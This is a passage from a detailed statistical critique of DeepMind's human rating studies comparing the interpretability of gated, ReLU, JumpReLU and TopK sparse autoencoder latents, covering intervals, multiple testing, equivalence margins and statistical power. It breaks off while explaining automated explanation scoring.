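The p-value suggests that the text is correct and the interval is 90%. If [0, 0.26] were a 95% interval, the standard error would be 0.13/1.96 = 0.066, and the estimate would lie 1.96 standard errors above zero. A one-sided test on the mean would then give p = 0.025. For a 90% interval, the same calculation gives p = 0.05, which is much closer to the reported 0.060. We shouldn't expect an exact match, because the reported test uses ranks. The first version of the paper also has 90%, as do the intervals for individual layers in the appendix. The error bars in the figure are 95% intervals, calculated separately for the share of each label, which may be how 95% got into the caption.

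The slip matters most to someone who reads only the figure. A 95% interval that just touches zero would imply a two-sided test on the verge of significance at the 5% level. The two-sided p-value is actually around 0.12, which is weaker evidence.

### Differences between layers and between raters

The researchers also tested whether the results depended on the model, site, layer or rater. They ran each test once on the labels, to see whether some latents were easier to interpret than others, and once on the label differences, to see whether the gap between gated and ReLU changed.

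| Compared | Test | p for labels | p for label differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Mann-Whitney | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Sites | Friedman | 0.92 | 0.047 |
| Layers of Pythia-2.8B | Page | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Layers of Pythia-2.8B | Friedman | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Layers of Gemma-7B | Page | 0.037 | 0.31 |
| Layers of Gemma-7B | Friedman | 0.003 | 0.64 |
| Raters, both models | Kruskal-Wallis | 0.01 | 0.71 |
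| Raters of Pythia-2.8B | Friedman | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Raters of Gemma-7B | Friedman | 0.03 | 0.76 |

The Friedman test compares ranks within matched groups. To compare layers, for example, it can rank them separately for each rater and then check whether some layers rank high more consistently than chance would explain. Page's test is similar but tests for a steady rise or fall from the first layer to the last. The Kruskal-Wallis test extends the Mann-Whitney test to more than two groups.

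In Gemma-7B, the layer clearly affected how interpretable the latents were (p = 0.003). Rajamanoharan and colleagues say that the differences between layers do not simply rise or fall with depth, although Page's test gives some evidence of a trend (p = 0.037). There is little sign that the layer affected the differences between gated and ReLU labels in this model (p = 0.31 and 0.64). In Pythia-2.8B, the labels themselves hardly varied by layer, but there is borderline evidence that the differences between gated and ReLU labels did.

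The raters also seem to have differed in the labels they gave. The test across both models gives p = 0.01, but the raters did not all see the same mixture of Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B latents, so part of that result could reflect the models. Testing Gemma-7B alone avoids this problem and still gives p = 0.03. The evidence for Pythia-2.8B alone is weak (p = 0.13).

These tests can't show how often two raters would have agreed on a latent, because only one person rated each. The researchers can compare only the raters' averages, and a rater with a low average may have been strict or may have drawn obscure latents. If labels have a standard deviation of about 0.8, the average of 24 labels varies by about 0.16 by chance alone. If two people had rated even a few dozen of the same latents, the researchers could have estimated how much a label depends on the latent and how much on the rater.

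Differences in rater strictness have little effect on the main comparison because pairing removes them. It would be more serious if some raters favoured gated latents and others ReLU latents, perhaps because they weighted weak activations differently. The label differences would then vary by rater. There is no sign of this in Gemma-7B (p = 0.76), but the p-value for Pythia-2.8B is 0.05. With five raters and 75 pairs, a real disagreement of this kind would be hard to distinguish from noise.

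### The MLP outputs

Gated latents from MLP outputs scored an average of 0.40 higher than ReLU latents, three times the average difference across all sites. At the other two sites combined, the differences sum to −1 over 114 pairs, an average of almost zero. If the researchers had rated only MLP latents, they would probably have reported that gated autoencoders are more interpretable.

The p-value of 0.003 is weaker evidence than it would be on its own, because the researchers ran many tests. The two versions of the paper report 24 p-values, 18 in the table of tests above and six from the signed-rank tests. Fifteen of these concern the difference between gated and ReLU. If the architecture had no effect on interpretability anywhere, 15 tests would still produce an average of about 0.75 p-values below 0.05. The study produced two, one for the MLP output and one for the comparison of sites,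 and both reflect the same pattern in the data.

A Bonferroni correction, which multiplies a p-value by the number of tests, makes a rough allowance for this. The answer depends on which tests count as chances to find the same thing:

| Tests counted | Number | Corrected p for the MLP output |
|---|---|---|
| The three sites | 3 | 0.009 |
| All tests of gated against ReLU | 15 | 0.045 |
| All reported tests | 24 | 0.072 |

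The tests overlap because they use the same labels, so the correction is stricter than it needs to be. The MLP result remains significant after the first two corrections but narrowly misses significance after the third. A significant result at the MLP output and insignificant results at the two other sites do not establish that the MLP output differs from them. The Friedman test addresses this directly and gives p = 0.047, which is weak evidence even before any correction.

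Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that the result is strongest at the MLP output but give no reason to expect a gated advantage there, which makes it harder to trust. The ReLU autoencoders for MLP outputs may have trained badly, but inactive latents are unlikely to explain why the advantage appeared only at that site. At layer 27 of Gemma-7B, fewer than 2% of the latents in any of the listed ReLU autoencoders for the MLP output were active on the evaluation text, compared with about 4% to 6% for the gated ones. The gap was much wider in the residual stream at the same layer, with at most 3% active for ReLU and at least 28% for gated, yet ratings for the residual stream leaned slightly towards ReLU overall. In several layers of Pythia-2.8B, nearly all the MLP latents of both types were active.

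Chance could plausibly explain at least part of the difference observed for MLP outputs. The largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too large, because a site is more likely to rank first if chance raised its estimate. The true difference is therefore probably smaller than 0.40 and could be close to zero. A new study would need roughly 165 pairs of MLP latents to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 with a one-sided test at the 5% level. That is almost as many pairs as this study had for all three sites.

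## The JumpReLU, gated and TopK comparison on Gemma 2 9B

In the second study, raters rated JumpReLU, gated and TopK latents similarly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues collected 405 ratings, 135 for each type, of latents from autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B. They did not include ReLU autoencoders, the standard design, so the ratings can't be used to compare directly how easy JumpReLU and ReLU latents are to understand.

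Google DeepMind's *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs* introduces JumpReLU as a replacement for the standard ReLU and says that it improves reconstruction "without a hit to interpretability". It names TopK and gated autoencoders as the methods for comparison, and someone who reads only this announcement could easily miss that ReLU was left out. The paper does not explain why. Researchers writing on Transformer Circuits had already found that gated and TopK autoencoders gave better reconstructions than ReLU ones, so the team may have wanted to test JumpReLU only against the strongest alternatives.

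### The sample

The researchers covered three sites (attention output, MLP output and residual stream) in each of layers 9, 20 and 31. For every site, layer and autoencoder type, they picked the three with L0 closest to 20, 75 and 150, giving 81 autoencoders in total. Five raters each labelled one latent from every autoencoder, in random order, for a total of 405 ratings. Each rater therefore judged 27 latents of each type.

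The design avoids two weaknesses of the gated study. All the dictionaries had the same size, about 131,000 latents, whereas most of the ReLU dictionaries in the gated study were 50% larger than the gated ones. The researchers also chose the autoencoders by sparsity and reported the targets. At equal L0, JumpReLU autoencoders reconstruct activations more faithfully than gated ones, so the ratings test whether the extra fidelity makes the latents harder for people to understand.

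The autoencoders are matched in sparsity only approximately. Researchers set the L0 of a TopK autoencoder directly, through k, but the L0 of the other two types depends on the sparsity coefficient λ, so the team used whichever trained autoencoder came nearest to the target. The paper does not list the L0 values of the chosen autoencoders. In a separate analysis of how often residual stream latents are active, Rajamanoharan and colleagues say that the autoencoders all had an L0 below 100. If the raters' latents came from the same autoencoders, those in the residual stream's "150" group were considerably sparser than the target, and perhaps not very different from the "75" group.

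The raters also saw no latents that ought to have scored badly. The researchers included an untrained autoencoder as a baseline when a language model scored latents, but not when humans rated them.

### Which gated loss the raters' latents came from

The team trained gated autoencoders with two different losses. The description of the rating study does not specify which one it used, but the legend of the results chart labels the gated bars "RI-L1", which stands for the modified loss.

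RI-L1 is short for reparameterisation-invariant L1. Write g for the positive part of a latent's gate pre-activation and d for its direction. The original penalty adds up the g's, and the modified one first multiplies each by the length of its direction:

penalty = λ(g₁‖d₁‖ + g₂‖d₂‖ + … + g_M‖d_M‖)

With this weighting, making the directions longer doesn't lower the loss, so their length no longer has to be fixed at 1. The researchers also let the auxiliary reconstruction update the decoder, instead of using a frozen copy. In the gated paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had found that unfreezing the decoder lowered fidelity in a one-layer model. On Gemma 2 9B, the loss with both changes gave about the same trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as the original.

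With the original loss, around 40% of the gated latents at layer 20 were dead, even though the researchers periodically restarted dead latents during training. The paper defines a latent as dead if it is active on fewer than one in ten million tokens, so many latents chosen at random for a rating study would have had hardly any text to show a rater. The modified loss avoided this problem without restarts.

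The gated latents in the two studies came from autoencoders trained with different losses. Those from Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B came from autoencoders trained with the original loss. Neither study had raters compare latents from the two losses.

### The results and their intervals

Rajamanoharan and colleagues present the results in a bar chart that shows how often each type received Yes, Maybe and No. They do not print the counts or percentages, so readers can only estimate the proportions from the heights of the bars. They conclude that all three types "exhibit similar rating distributions".

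Each bar has a 95% confidence interval based on the binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in a fixed number of independent trials. For the Yes bar, a Yes counts as a success and a Maybe or No counts as a failure. The Maybe and No bars work the same way.

Suppose that half of one type's 135 ratings were Yes. To find the interval, imagine many new sets of 135 ratings in which every rating has a 50% chance of being Yes. The number of Yes labels would vary from set to set. Its 2.5th percentile is 56 and its 97.5th percentile is 79, so the interval runs from 41.5% to 58.5%. The usual approximation gives nearly the same answer:

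1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 135) = 0.084

or ±8.4 percentage points. A comparison involves two such frequencies, each with its own sampling error. If the errors are independent, their variances add, and the margin for the difference is √2 times as large:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 135) = 0.119

or about ±12 points. Suppose that JumpReLU and gated latents had both received Yes exactly half the time. The data would still be compatible with a true difference of up to about 12 points in either direction. The margins shrink somewhat for frequencies far from 50%. At 20%, they are ±6.7 points for one type and ±9.5 for a difference.

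The chart shows intervals for the separate frequencies but not for the differences between them, so readers may check whether the bars' intervals overlap. That test is too strict, because two intervals can overlap even when the interval for their difference excludes zero. For example, if 57% of JumpReLU latents and 43% of gated latents had received Yes, their intervals would overlap, at about 49% to 65% and 35% to 51%, but the interval for the difference would be about 2 to 26 points.

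The formula also assumes that all 135 ratings had the same chance of being Yes, although they came from 27 autoencoders and five raters. If the chance were 80% for half of the autoencoders and 20% for the other half, the overall frequency would still be 50%. But it would vary by only about ±6.7 points in repeated samples from the same autoencoders, instead of ±8.4, because every autoencoder contributes exactly five ratings. The intervals are therefore, if anything, too wide for these autoencoders and raters, but they may be too narrow for the architectures in general, because new training runs or a new panel of raters could change the frequencies in ways the formula doesn't account for.

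### The matched ratings

The paper does not report a paired test, although the design allowed one. Every rater judged a JumpReLU, a gated and a TopK latent from the same site and layer, at roughly the same sparsity. The 405 ratings therefore form 135 matched triples. The researchers could have applied the signed-rank test from the gated study to each pair of types, or used a Friedman test to compare all three at once.

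How much a paired analysis would have narrowed the margins depends on how similar the matched labels were. In an invented example, 75 of the 135 JumpReLU latents receive Yes, compared with 63 of the gated ones. The difference is 12 latents, or 8.9 points. Only the pairs in which exactly one latent received Yes contribute to this difference:

| | Labels in a pair unrelated | Labels in a pair similar |
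|---|---|---|
| Both Yes | 35 | 54 |
| Only JumpReLU Yes | 40 | 21 |
| Only gated Yes | 28 | 9 |
| Neither Yes | 32 | 51 |
| Difference | 8.9 points | 8.9 points |
| 95% margin with pairing | ±11.9 points | ±7.8 points |

In the first column, pairing doesn't narrow the margin, which is as wide as it would be for two independent samples. In the second column, the site, layer and rater largely determine the label, so pairing makes the same 8.9-point difference distinguishable from zero. The real data are probably closer to the first column, since matched latents are still separate random draws. A paired test might well have left the conclusion unchanged, but we can't confirm this from the chart alone.

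The chart also treats Yes, Maybe and No as unordered categories, so a small shift from No to Maybe and another from Maybe to Yes might go unnoticed in each bar, even though both are in the same direction. Scoring the labels 0, 1 and 2, as in the gated study, would have combined such shifts into one number and put the two studies' results on the same scale. If the differences within pairs had varied as much as in the gated study, 135 pairs would have given a 90% interval of about ±0.15 around the mean difference, nearly as precise as that study's ±0.13.

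### Pooling the sparsity levels

Each bar combines ratings from all three sparsity levels, which could hide differences between the types. Suppose the true chance of a Yes depended on sparsity like this:

| Target L0 | JumpReLU | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 55% |
| 75 | 55% | 55% |
| 150 | 40% | 55% |
| All levels | 55% | 55% |

In this invented example, the overall frequencies are identical, yet a researcher should prefer JumpReLU for a very sparse autoencoder and gated for a dense one. Sparsity plausibly matters in practice too, since Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the most frequently active JumpReLU latents become more interpretable as autoencoders get sparser.

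Separate charts for each level would have helped only with large differences, because the groups are small. These are the margins at a frequency of 50%:

| Ratings included | Ratings per type | 95% margin for one type | 95% margin for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 135 | ±8.4 points | ±11.9 points |
| One sparsity level, one site or one layer | 45 | ±14.6 points | ±20.7 points |
| One site in one layer | 15 | ±25.3 points | ±35.8 points |

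At an L0 of 20, the hypothetical 15-point advantage for JumpReLU would be within the margin of error. Differences between sites would also be hard to detect. In the gated study, almost all of the gated advantage over ReLU came from the MLP output. The JumpReLU paper does not break down the human ratings by site, and with 45 ratings per type, a similar pattern would have been visible only if it were strong.

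### One model and an unpublished check

Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude from these ratings and from scores by a language model that the average JumpReLU latent is about as interpretable as the average gated or TopK latent. They see studying only one language model as a key limitation. Results might differ for models with another architecture or training procedure, and the researchers would welcome attempts to replicate their results on other model families.

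They add that preliminary experiments with JumpReLU on the Pythia models gave "very similar results", both for fidelity at a given sparsity and for interpretability. The paper contains no data from these experiments and doesn't specify which Pythia models the team used, how many latents were examined, or whether people or a language model judged them. The remark makes it less likely that the team had seen a clear reversal on another model without reporting it. But without a sample size, nobody can tell how large a difference the Pythia experiments could have missed, so these experiments add little to the evidence from Gemma 2 9B.

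*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), the report released with the team's JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma 2, reprints the chart and finds "little discernible difference" between the three types. This is not a replication, because the chart shows the same 405 ratings.

The researchers' other main reservation is that it is unclear how well interpretability ratings predict whether an autoencoder will be useful, for example for tracing how a model computes an answer or for controlling its behaviour. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including several members of the same team, later used sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used to build the detector, and reported a negative result. This does not count against any one of the three types, but it supports the researchers' caution about treating interpretable latents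 as evidence of usefulness.

### The case for JumpReLU

Rajamanoharan and colleagues call JumpReLU autoencoders "a mild improvement" over existing training methods. The raters did not favour JumpReLU, so the reasons to prefer it are its fidelity and training efficiency.

JumpReLU reconstructions were consistently more faithful than gated ones across the sites and layers tested. They were also at least as faithful as TopK reconstructions at a given L0, and often slightly more so.

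JumpReLU autoencoders are also more efficient to train than gated or TopK autoencoders. They don't need the second decoder pass used to train gated autoencoders, or the partial sort that TopK autoencoders use to find their largest pre-activations. The researchers sped up the sort with an approximate algorithm after checking that it gave similar results. The JumpReLU loss also needs no auxiliary term, whereas the TopK autoencoders in the study used one to prevent dead latents.

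Researchers can also train JumpReLU autoencoders to a chosen L0, as with TopK. For this, Rajamanoharan and colleagues replace the usual sparsity penalty with

λ(L0 / target − 1)²

where L0 here means the number of latents active on a token. The penalty is zero when that number equals the target and grows as it moves away in either direction. In a test on the layer 20 residual stream, the trained autoencoders ended up close to their target L0 and had a similar trade-off between sparsity and fidelity to those trained with the usual loss.

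However, JumpReLU adds two settings, the initial threshold and the width of the window used to estimate the threshold's slope. The researchers found that the default values worked reliably across models, sites and layers. JumpReLU autoencoders also have more latents that activate very often than gated autoencoders do, though no more than TopK autoencoders.

The argument for JumpReLU holds only if any undetected difference in interpretability is too small to matter. If the share of latents rated Yes were 10 percentage points lower for JumpReLU than for TopK, this study could easily have failed to detect it, and some users might not think slightly better reconstructions make up for that. The argument is stronger against gated autoencoders, because JumpReLU's gain in fidelity over them was more consistent and it requires substantially less computation.

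Training efficiency mattered to Google DeepMind because it planned to release hundreds of autoencoders covering every layer of two models. It has since continued to use JumpReLU. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a new set of JumpReLU autoencoders for all layers of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

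## Finding no clear difference and showing equality

The gated study gives good evidence that gated latents are at least as interpretable as ReLU latents. It supports the claim that the two are equally interpretable only if a difference of more than 0.26 on the 0–2 label scale counts as negligible. The JumpReLU study could have missed larger differences, and it provides only indirect evidence about ReLU autoencoders.

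### Three claims and the evidence they need

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference. Unsurprising data don't show that there is no difference, because small studies rarely produce surprising data even when a difference exists. With only two pairs of latents, for example, the signed-rank test can't give a one-sided p-value below 0.25, however much the architectures differ. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, advises researchers with a high p-value to report only that they found no statistically significant difference. Many researchers go further and claim equivalence. According to *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, Greene and colleagues reviewed 88 medical reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test for superiority was non-significant.

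To show equality, researchers must first choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference they are willing to call negligible. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains a common method called two one-sided tests. One test checks whether the data rule out differences at or below minus the margin, and the other checks whether they rule out differences at or above plus the margin. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, researchers can conclude that the two things are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two limits. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on one side.

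Showing non-inferiority requires only one of these tests. A researcher who wants to replace ReLU autoencoders with gated ones may care only whether the gated latents are worse, in which case the upper end of the interval doesn't matter.

| Claim about gated and ReLU latents | Where the 90% interval must lie | Margin needed for [0, 0.26] |
|---|---|---|
| No difference detected | It includes zero | None |
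| Gated is not worse (non-inferiority) | Above minus the margin | Anything above 0 |
| ReLU is not worse (non-inferiority) | Below the margin | Above 0.26 |
| The two are equal within the margin (equivalence) | Between minus the margin and the margin | Above 0.26 |

If a reader chooses a margin of 0.20, the observed difference of 0.13 is 0.33 above the lower limit of −0.20. With a standard error of 0.079, that is 4.2 standard errors, so the data easily rule out a gated disadvantage of 0.20. The difference is only 0.07, or 0.9 standard errors, below the upper limit (p = 0.19), so a gated advantage of 0.20 remains plausible and the reader can't claim equivalence. Lakens calls such a result undetermined, because the data establish neither a difference nor equivalence. With a margin of 0.30, the difference is 2.2 standard errors below the upper limit (p = 0.016), and the same data show equivalence.

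A difference of 0.13 is equivalent to 13 in every 100 latents moving up one label. The top of the interval is equivalent to 26 in 100 moving up one label, or 13 in 100 moving from No to Yes.

The margins needed also depend on which latents the claim covers:

| Latents compared | Margin needed for "gated is not worse" | Margin needed for "equal" |
|---|---|---|
| All | above 0 | above 0.26 |
| Pythia-2.8B | above 0.07 | above 0.33 |
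| Gemma-7B | above 0.04 | above 0.29 |
| MLP output | none, since gated scored higher | above 0.63 |
| Attention output | above 0.16 | above 0.26 |
| Residual stream | above 0.28 | above 0.28 |

Non-inferiority is therefore well supported for the average over the three sites, but not for each site separately. In the residual stream, gated latents could still be worse by a quarter of a label.

### How large a difference is negligible

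The gated study set no equivalence margin in advance, and anyone who chooses one now already knows whether it will show equivalence. Established guidance from other fields helps a little. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (Axelsson, 2025) reviews several ways of choosing a margin in medicine.

One way to set the equivalence margin is to use the smallest difference that matters to patients. For questionnaires, Axelsson cites this as typically 0.25 to 0.5 standard deviations. If the two labels in a pair vary independently, the scatter of the label differences in the gated study implies a standard deviation of about 0.73 for a single label, so the range becomes 0.18 to 0.37 on the label scale. The gated study shows equivalence with a margin of 0.37 but not with one of 0.18. However, there is little reason to expect a convention for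 patients' symptoms to suit latents.

A stricter approach is to consider how large a difference researchers would have called a real advantage. Axelsson argues that if a field considers a difference noteworthy when it favors a treatment, researchers can't call the same difference unimportant when they want to show equality. In the gated study, an average difference slightly above 0.13 would have been statistically significant, and a paper introducing gated autoencoders could reasonably have presented it as an advantage. A reader who would have accepted that claim could hardly regard 0.26 as negligible.

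Lakens suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical basis for a margin use the smallest difference they have the resources to test reliably. With 171 pairs, the gated study had an 80% chance of showing equivalence within about 0.23 if the true difference was zero. The interval extends past this margin too.

Gated autoencoders are easier to justify, because they need only about half as many active latents for comparable fidelity. A researcher who reads every active latent might well accept slightly less interpretable latents in return for a shorter list. The study gives little reason to think that gated latents are less interpretable, at least on average.

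Axelsson points out that poorly delivered treatments tend to look alike, so sloppiness makes equivalence easier to show and difference harder. Similarly, tired raters or an uninformative dashboard would bring the labels for all architectures closer together. Medical researchers can guard against this with a placebo group. The equivalent here would be latents from an untrained autoencoder, which neither DeepMind study included. In the gated study, labels differed clearly between layers of Gemma-7B, so the raters could evidently detect some real differences. The JumpReLU paper does not report a comparable check.

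### What the studies could have detected

The power of a study is its chance of detecting a true difference of a given size. For the gated study, it follows from the standard error:

1. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, the estimate is significant if it exceeds 1.645 × 0.079 = 0.130.
2. For 80% of estimates to exceed 0.130, the true difference has to be another 0.842 standard errors higher, which adds 0.842 × 0.079 = 0.067.
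3. The detectable difference is 0.130 + 0.067 = 0.197, or about 0.20.

This calculation assumes that the average is normally distributed, the pairs are independent and the scatter doesn't depend on the true difference. It also uses a test on the mean instead of the researchers' rank test. It still gives a good idea of the study's limits. If the true difference were 0.20, equivalent to 20 latents in 100 moving up one label, one in five studies like this one would miss it. Such studies would miss a true difference of 0.13 half the time and one of 0.05 about 84% of the time.

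For the JumpReLU study, the calculation compares the shares of Yes labels for two types with 135 ratings each. If both shares are near 50%, the difference detectable with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level is

(1.96 + 0.842) × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 135) = 0.17

or 17 percentage points. This assumes independent ratings and ignores the matching between types. For shares near 20%, the figure drops to about 14 points. It rises to about 20 points with a Bonferroni correction for the three possible comparisons among JumpReLU, gated and TopK.

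If the true Yes rates were 55% for gated latents and 45% for JumpReLU latents, a study of this size would have only a 38% chance of detecting the difference. Even if both had received exactly the same Yes rate in the study, at about 50%, the result would have shown only that their true rates were within just over 10 points of each other.

Both DeepMind studies found similar ratings, but their agreement is weaker evidence of equality than it seems. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) criticises projects that count a non-significant result as successfully replicated when the second study is also non-significant. Researchers can nearly always get two non-significant results by making the samples small enough.

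### Comparing JumpReLU with ReLU through gated

Raters never compared JumpReLU latents with ReLU latents, but gated latents appeared in both studies and can serve as a link:

JumpReLU − ReLU = (JumpReLU − gated) + (gated − ReLU)

Small losses can accumulate in such chains. Axelsson warns that if treatment C is non-inferior to B, and B to A, C may still be worse than A by more than the margin. With a margin of 0.15 at each step, JumpReLU latents could score almost 0.30 below ReLU latents even if both steps stayed within the margin. Here the estimate for one step is favourable, since gated latents scored 0.13 above ReLU latents, but the comparison of JumpReLU with ReLU still carries the uncertainty of both steps.

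An illustration needs three assumptions, because the JumpReLU paper does not print its counts. Suppose that JumpReLU and gated latents had the same average label, that label differences within matched pairs varied as much as in the gated study, and that the errors of the two studies were independent. The standard error of the JumpReLU–gated comparison would then be 1.03/√135 = 0.089. For independent errors, the squares of the standard errors add:

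√(0.079² + 0.089²) = 0.119

The estimated advantage of JumpReLU over ReLU would be 0 + 0.13 = 0.13, with a 90% interval of ±0.20, or about [−0.07, 0.33]. This would rule out a JumpReLU disadvantage of 0.10 but would be far from showing equivalence. If JumpReLU latents had averaged 0.10 below gated ones, a difference hardly noticeable in the published chart, the interval would move down to [−0.17, 0.23].

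The calculation also treats "gated minus ReLU" as one fixed quantity, but this gap could differ between the studies because they used different language models, rating questions and gated losses, and possibly different raters. For example, raters answering the JumpReLU study's question might have rated ReLU latents even lower because of their many weak activations. JumpReLU's true advantage would then be larger than the calculated one.

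None of this is measured, but if the gap between gated and ReLU typically varied by 0.1 from one such setting to another, the standard error would rise from 0.119 to √(0.119² + 0.1²) = 0.155. The 90% interval would widen to about [−0.13, 0.39].

### Shared autoencoders and raters

A claim about architectures covers all the autoencoders that could be trained with a given design, including those from other training runs. The raters saw latents from only some of these, and a tenth latent from the same autoencoder adds less information than a first latent from another, which statisticians call clustering. Matching each gated latent with a ReLU latent from the same site and layer doesn't remove clustering, because the gap between those two autoencoders may itself be unusual.

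A standard formula estimates how many independent pairs the clustered ones are worth:

effective pairs = pairs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of pairs per cluster and ρ is the correlation between the label differences of pairs in the same cluster. In the gated study, the 171 pairs came from 27 combinations of site and layer, so m averages 6.3. The paper contains no estimate of ρ, but a few possible values show how much it matters:

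| Assumed correlation ρ | Effective pairs | 90% interval for gated minus ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 171 | [0, 0.26] |
| 0.05 | 135 | [−0.02, 0.28] |
| 0.10 | 112 | [−0.03, 0.29] |
| 0.20 | 83 | [−0.06, 0.32] |

Non-inferiority survives these corrections with a margin of 0.10, and the margin needed for equivalence grows slightly.

Ratings also cluster by rater. In the JumpReLU study, five raters supplied all 405 labels. Suppose each rater leaned towards one type of autoencoder, and these leanings had a standard deviation of 0.2 labels. An average over five raters would then have a standard error of at least 0.2/√5 = 0.09, even if each rater judged thousands of latents, and only adding raters could lower that minimum. The leanings may well be smaller than the 0.2 assumed here. In the gated study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found borderline evidence that raters' leanings differed on Pythia-2.8B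 and no such evidence on Gemma-7B.

### About equal, slightly better or undecided

The best argument that gated and ReLU latents are about equally interpretable is that interpretability varies far more within each architecture than it does between their averages. Under a normal approximation, a random gated latent has about a 55% chance of being clearer than a random ReLU latent from the same site and layer, or 60% at the top of the interval. At two of the three sites, the average difference is practically zero. The choice of architecture therefore makes little difference to a researcher's chance of understanding a particular latent.

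The case for a slight gated advantage is that the estimate is positive and nearly the same for Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, and that there is a plausible mechanism, since gated autoencoders seem to learn better directions. A likelihood ratio measures how much the data favour one value over another. Under the normal approximation, the observed average is 3.9 times as likely if the true difference is 0.13 as it is if the true difference is zero. But 0.13 is the value that fits best, and Halsey warns against choosing the alternative after seeing the data. A difference of 0.20, chosen in advance, would be favoured over zero by a factor of only 2.6. Both ratios are well below 8, which a proposal cited by Halsey treats as moderately strong evidence. The advantage also comes almost entirely from the MLP outputs, where nobody had predicted it.

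The question of equality can also be left undecided. The estimate of 0.13 lies exactly halfway between 0 and 0.26, so the data fit a true difference of 0.26 as well as they fit no difference. Clustering makes both values even easier to reconcile with the results. This is the most defensible reading on equality, because one of the other two depends on a margin that nobody set and the other on rather weak evidence. It would be too cautious an answer to whether gated latents are worse overall, since the data rule out all but a small average disadvantage.

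The papers' wording varies between non-inferiority and equality. "At least comparable", from the first version of the gated paper, is a claim of non-inferiority and fits the interval well. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use "similarly interpretable" in the abstracts of both versions, which suggests that the latents are neither more nor less interpretable. In the conference version, they also write that they "have confirmed" that the latents are comparably interpretable, although the estimate and its interval had not changed.

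Rajamanoharan and colleagues make both kinds of claim about JumpReLU. In the abstract, they write that its gain in fidelity "does not come at the cost of interpretability", which is a claim of non-inferiority to gated and TopK autoencoders. Elsewhere they write that the three types are similarly interpretable, which is a claim of equivalence. Without a stated margin, a reader can't tell how large a loss of interpretability the human ratings were supposed to rule out.

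### A study that could decide

Suppose researchers agreed in advance that 0.10 is negligible, so that at most 10 latents in 100 could move up one label. Lakens gives an approximate formula for the number of pairs needed. With 80% power, two one-sided tests at the 5% level and a true difference of zero, it becomes

pairs = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (standard deviation / margin)²

The second number is 1.282 instead of 0.842 because the study has to pass both tests, so the 20% risk of failure is split between them. With the gated study's standard deviation of 1.03, the result is 8.57 × (1.03/0.10)², or about 910 pairs, more than five times as many as the gated study had. A non-inferiority study needs fewer pairs, as *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* notes, because it requires only one test.

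| Margin | Pairs needed for equivalence | Pairs needed for non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | about 100 | about 75 |
| 0.20 | about 230 | about 165 |
| 0.10 | about 910 | about 655 |
| 0.05 | about 3,630 | about 2,620 |

These figures are for independent pairs, and clustering raises them. If ρ is 0.05, latents from 27 pairs of autoencoders cannot be worth more than 27/0.05 = 540 independent pairs, however many are rated, so repeating the gated study with more latents would not be enough. With ten pairs of latents from each pair of autoencoders, the study would need 1,320 pairs of latents from 132 pairs of autoencoders, by the formula for effective pairs. The researchers could reach 132 by using three sites in each of 11 layers at four levels of sparsity.

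The same raters should judge JumpReLU, gated and ReLU latents from the same language model to avoid the indirect comparison. The dictionaries should be of equal size, and the question should cover the whole range of activations. The study would use 3,960 latents from 396 autoencoders, or 198 latents for each of 20 raters, about two and a half times as many as each rater judged in the JumpReLU study. Randomly mixing in a few dozen latents from untrained autoencoders would show whether the raters can recognise latents that ought to score badly. Training the autoencoders would take a lot of work, but Google DeepMind has trained hundreds for its public releases. The human ratings would probably be harder to arrange, which is one reason researchers use language models for larger samples.

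A study of this size would have an 80% chance of showing equivalence if the true difference between gated and ReLU is zero, and would almost certainly detect the gated advantage if it is 0.13. A true difference of 0.05 would be harder to resolve, because the 90% interval would extend about 0.06 either side of the estimate and could easily include both zero and 0.10. The researchers would need about 2,620 effective pairs for an 80% chance of showing that a difference of 0.05 is below the 0.10 margin.

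## Automated scores and comparisons by other groups

A language model can score far more latents than a panel of people, so automated scoring can pick up differences too small for either DeepMind rating study to detect. In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had Gemini Flash, a Google language model, score about 154,000 latents from the same three types of autoencoder that people had rated. The average scores differed slightly between types. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere have also compared autoencoder types, mostly with automated measures. In most of these comparisons the newer types are hard to tell apart, and some of the comparisons favour them over ReLU autoencoders.

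### From an explanation to a score

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the usual method in 2023 for single neurons, and other researchers soon applied it to latents. It has four steps:

1. Collect passages in which the latent is active, and record its activation on every token.
2. Show the passages and activations to a language model, which writes an explanation of the latent.
3. Give a language model the explanation and some text without the activations, and have it predict the activation on each token.
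4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

Take again the imagined latent that is strongly active on quantities in recipes and weakly active on some dates. If the explanation is "quantities in recipes", the predictions for a short passage might look like this, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Token | True activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| Posted | 0 | 0 |
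| June | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 |
| : | 0 | 0 |
| two | 8 | 10 |
| cups | 4 | 6 |
| of | 0 | 0 |
| flour | 0 | 0 |

Both columns have an average of 2. With t for the true activation and p for the predicted one, the Pearson correlation is

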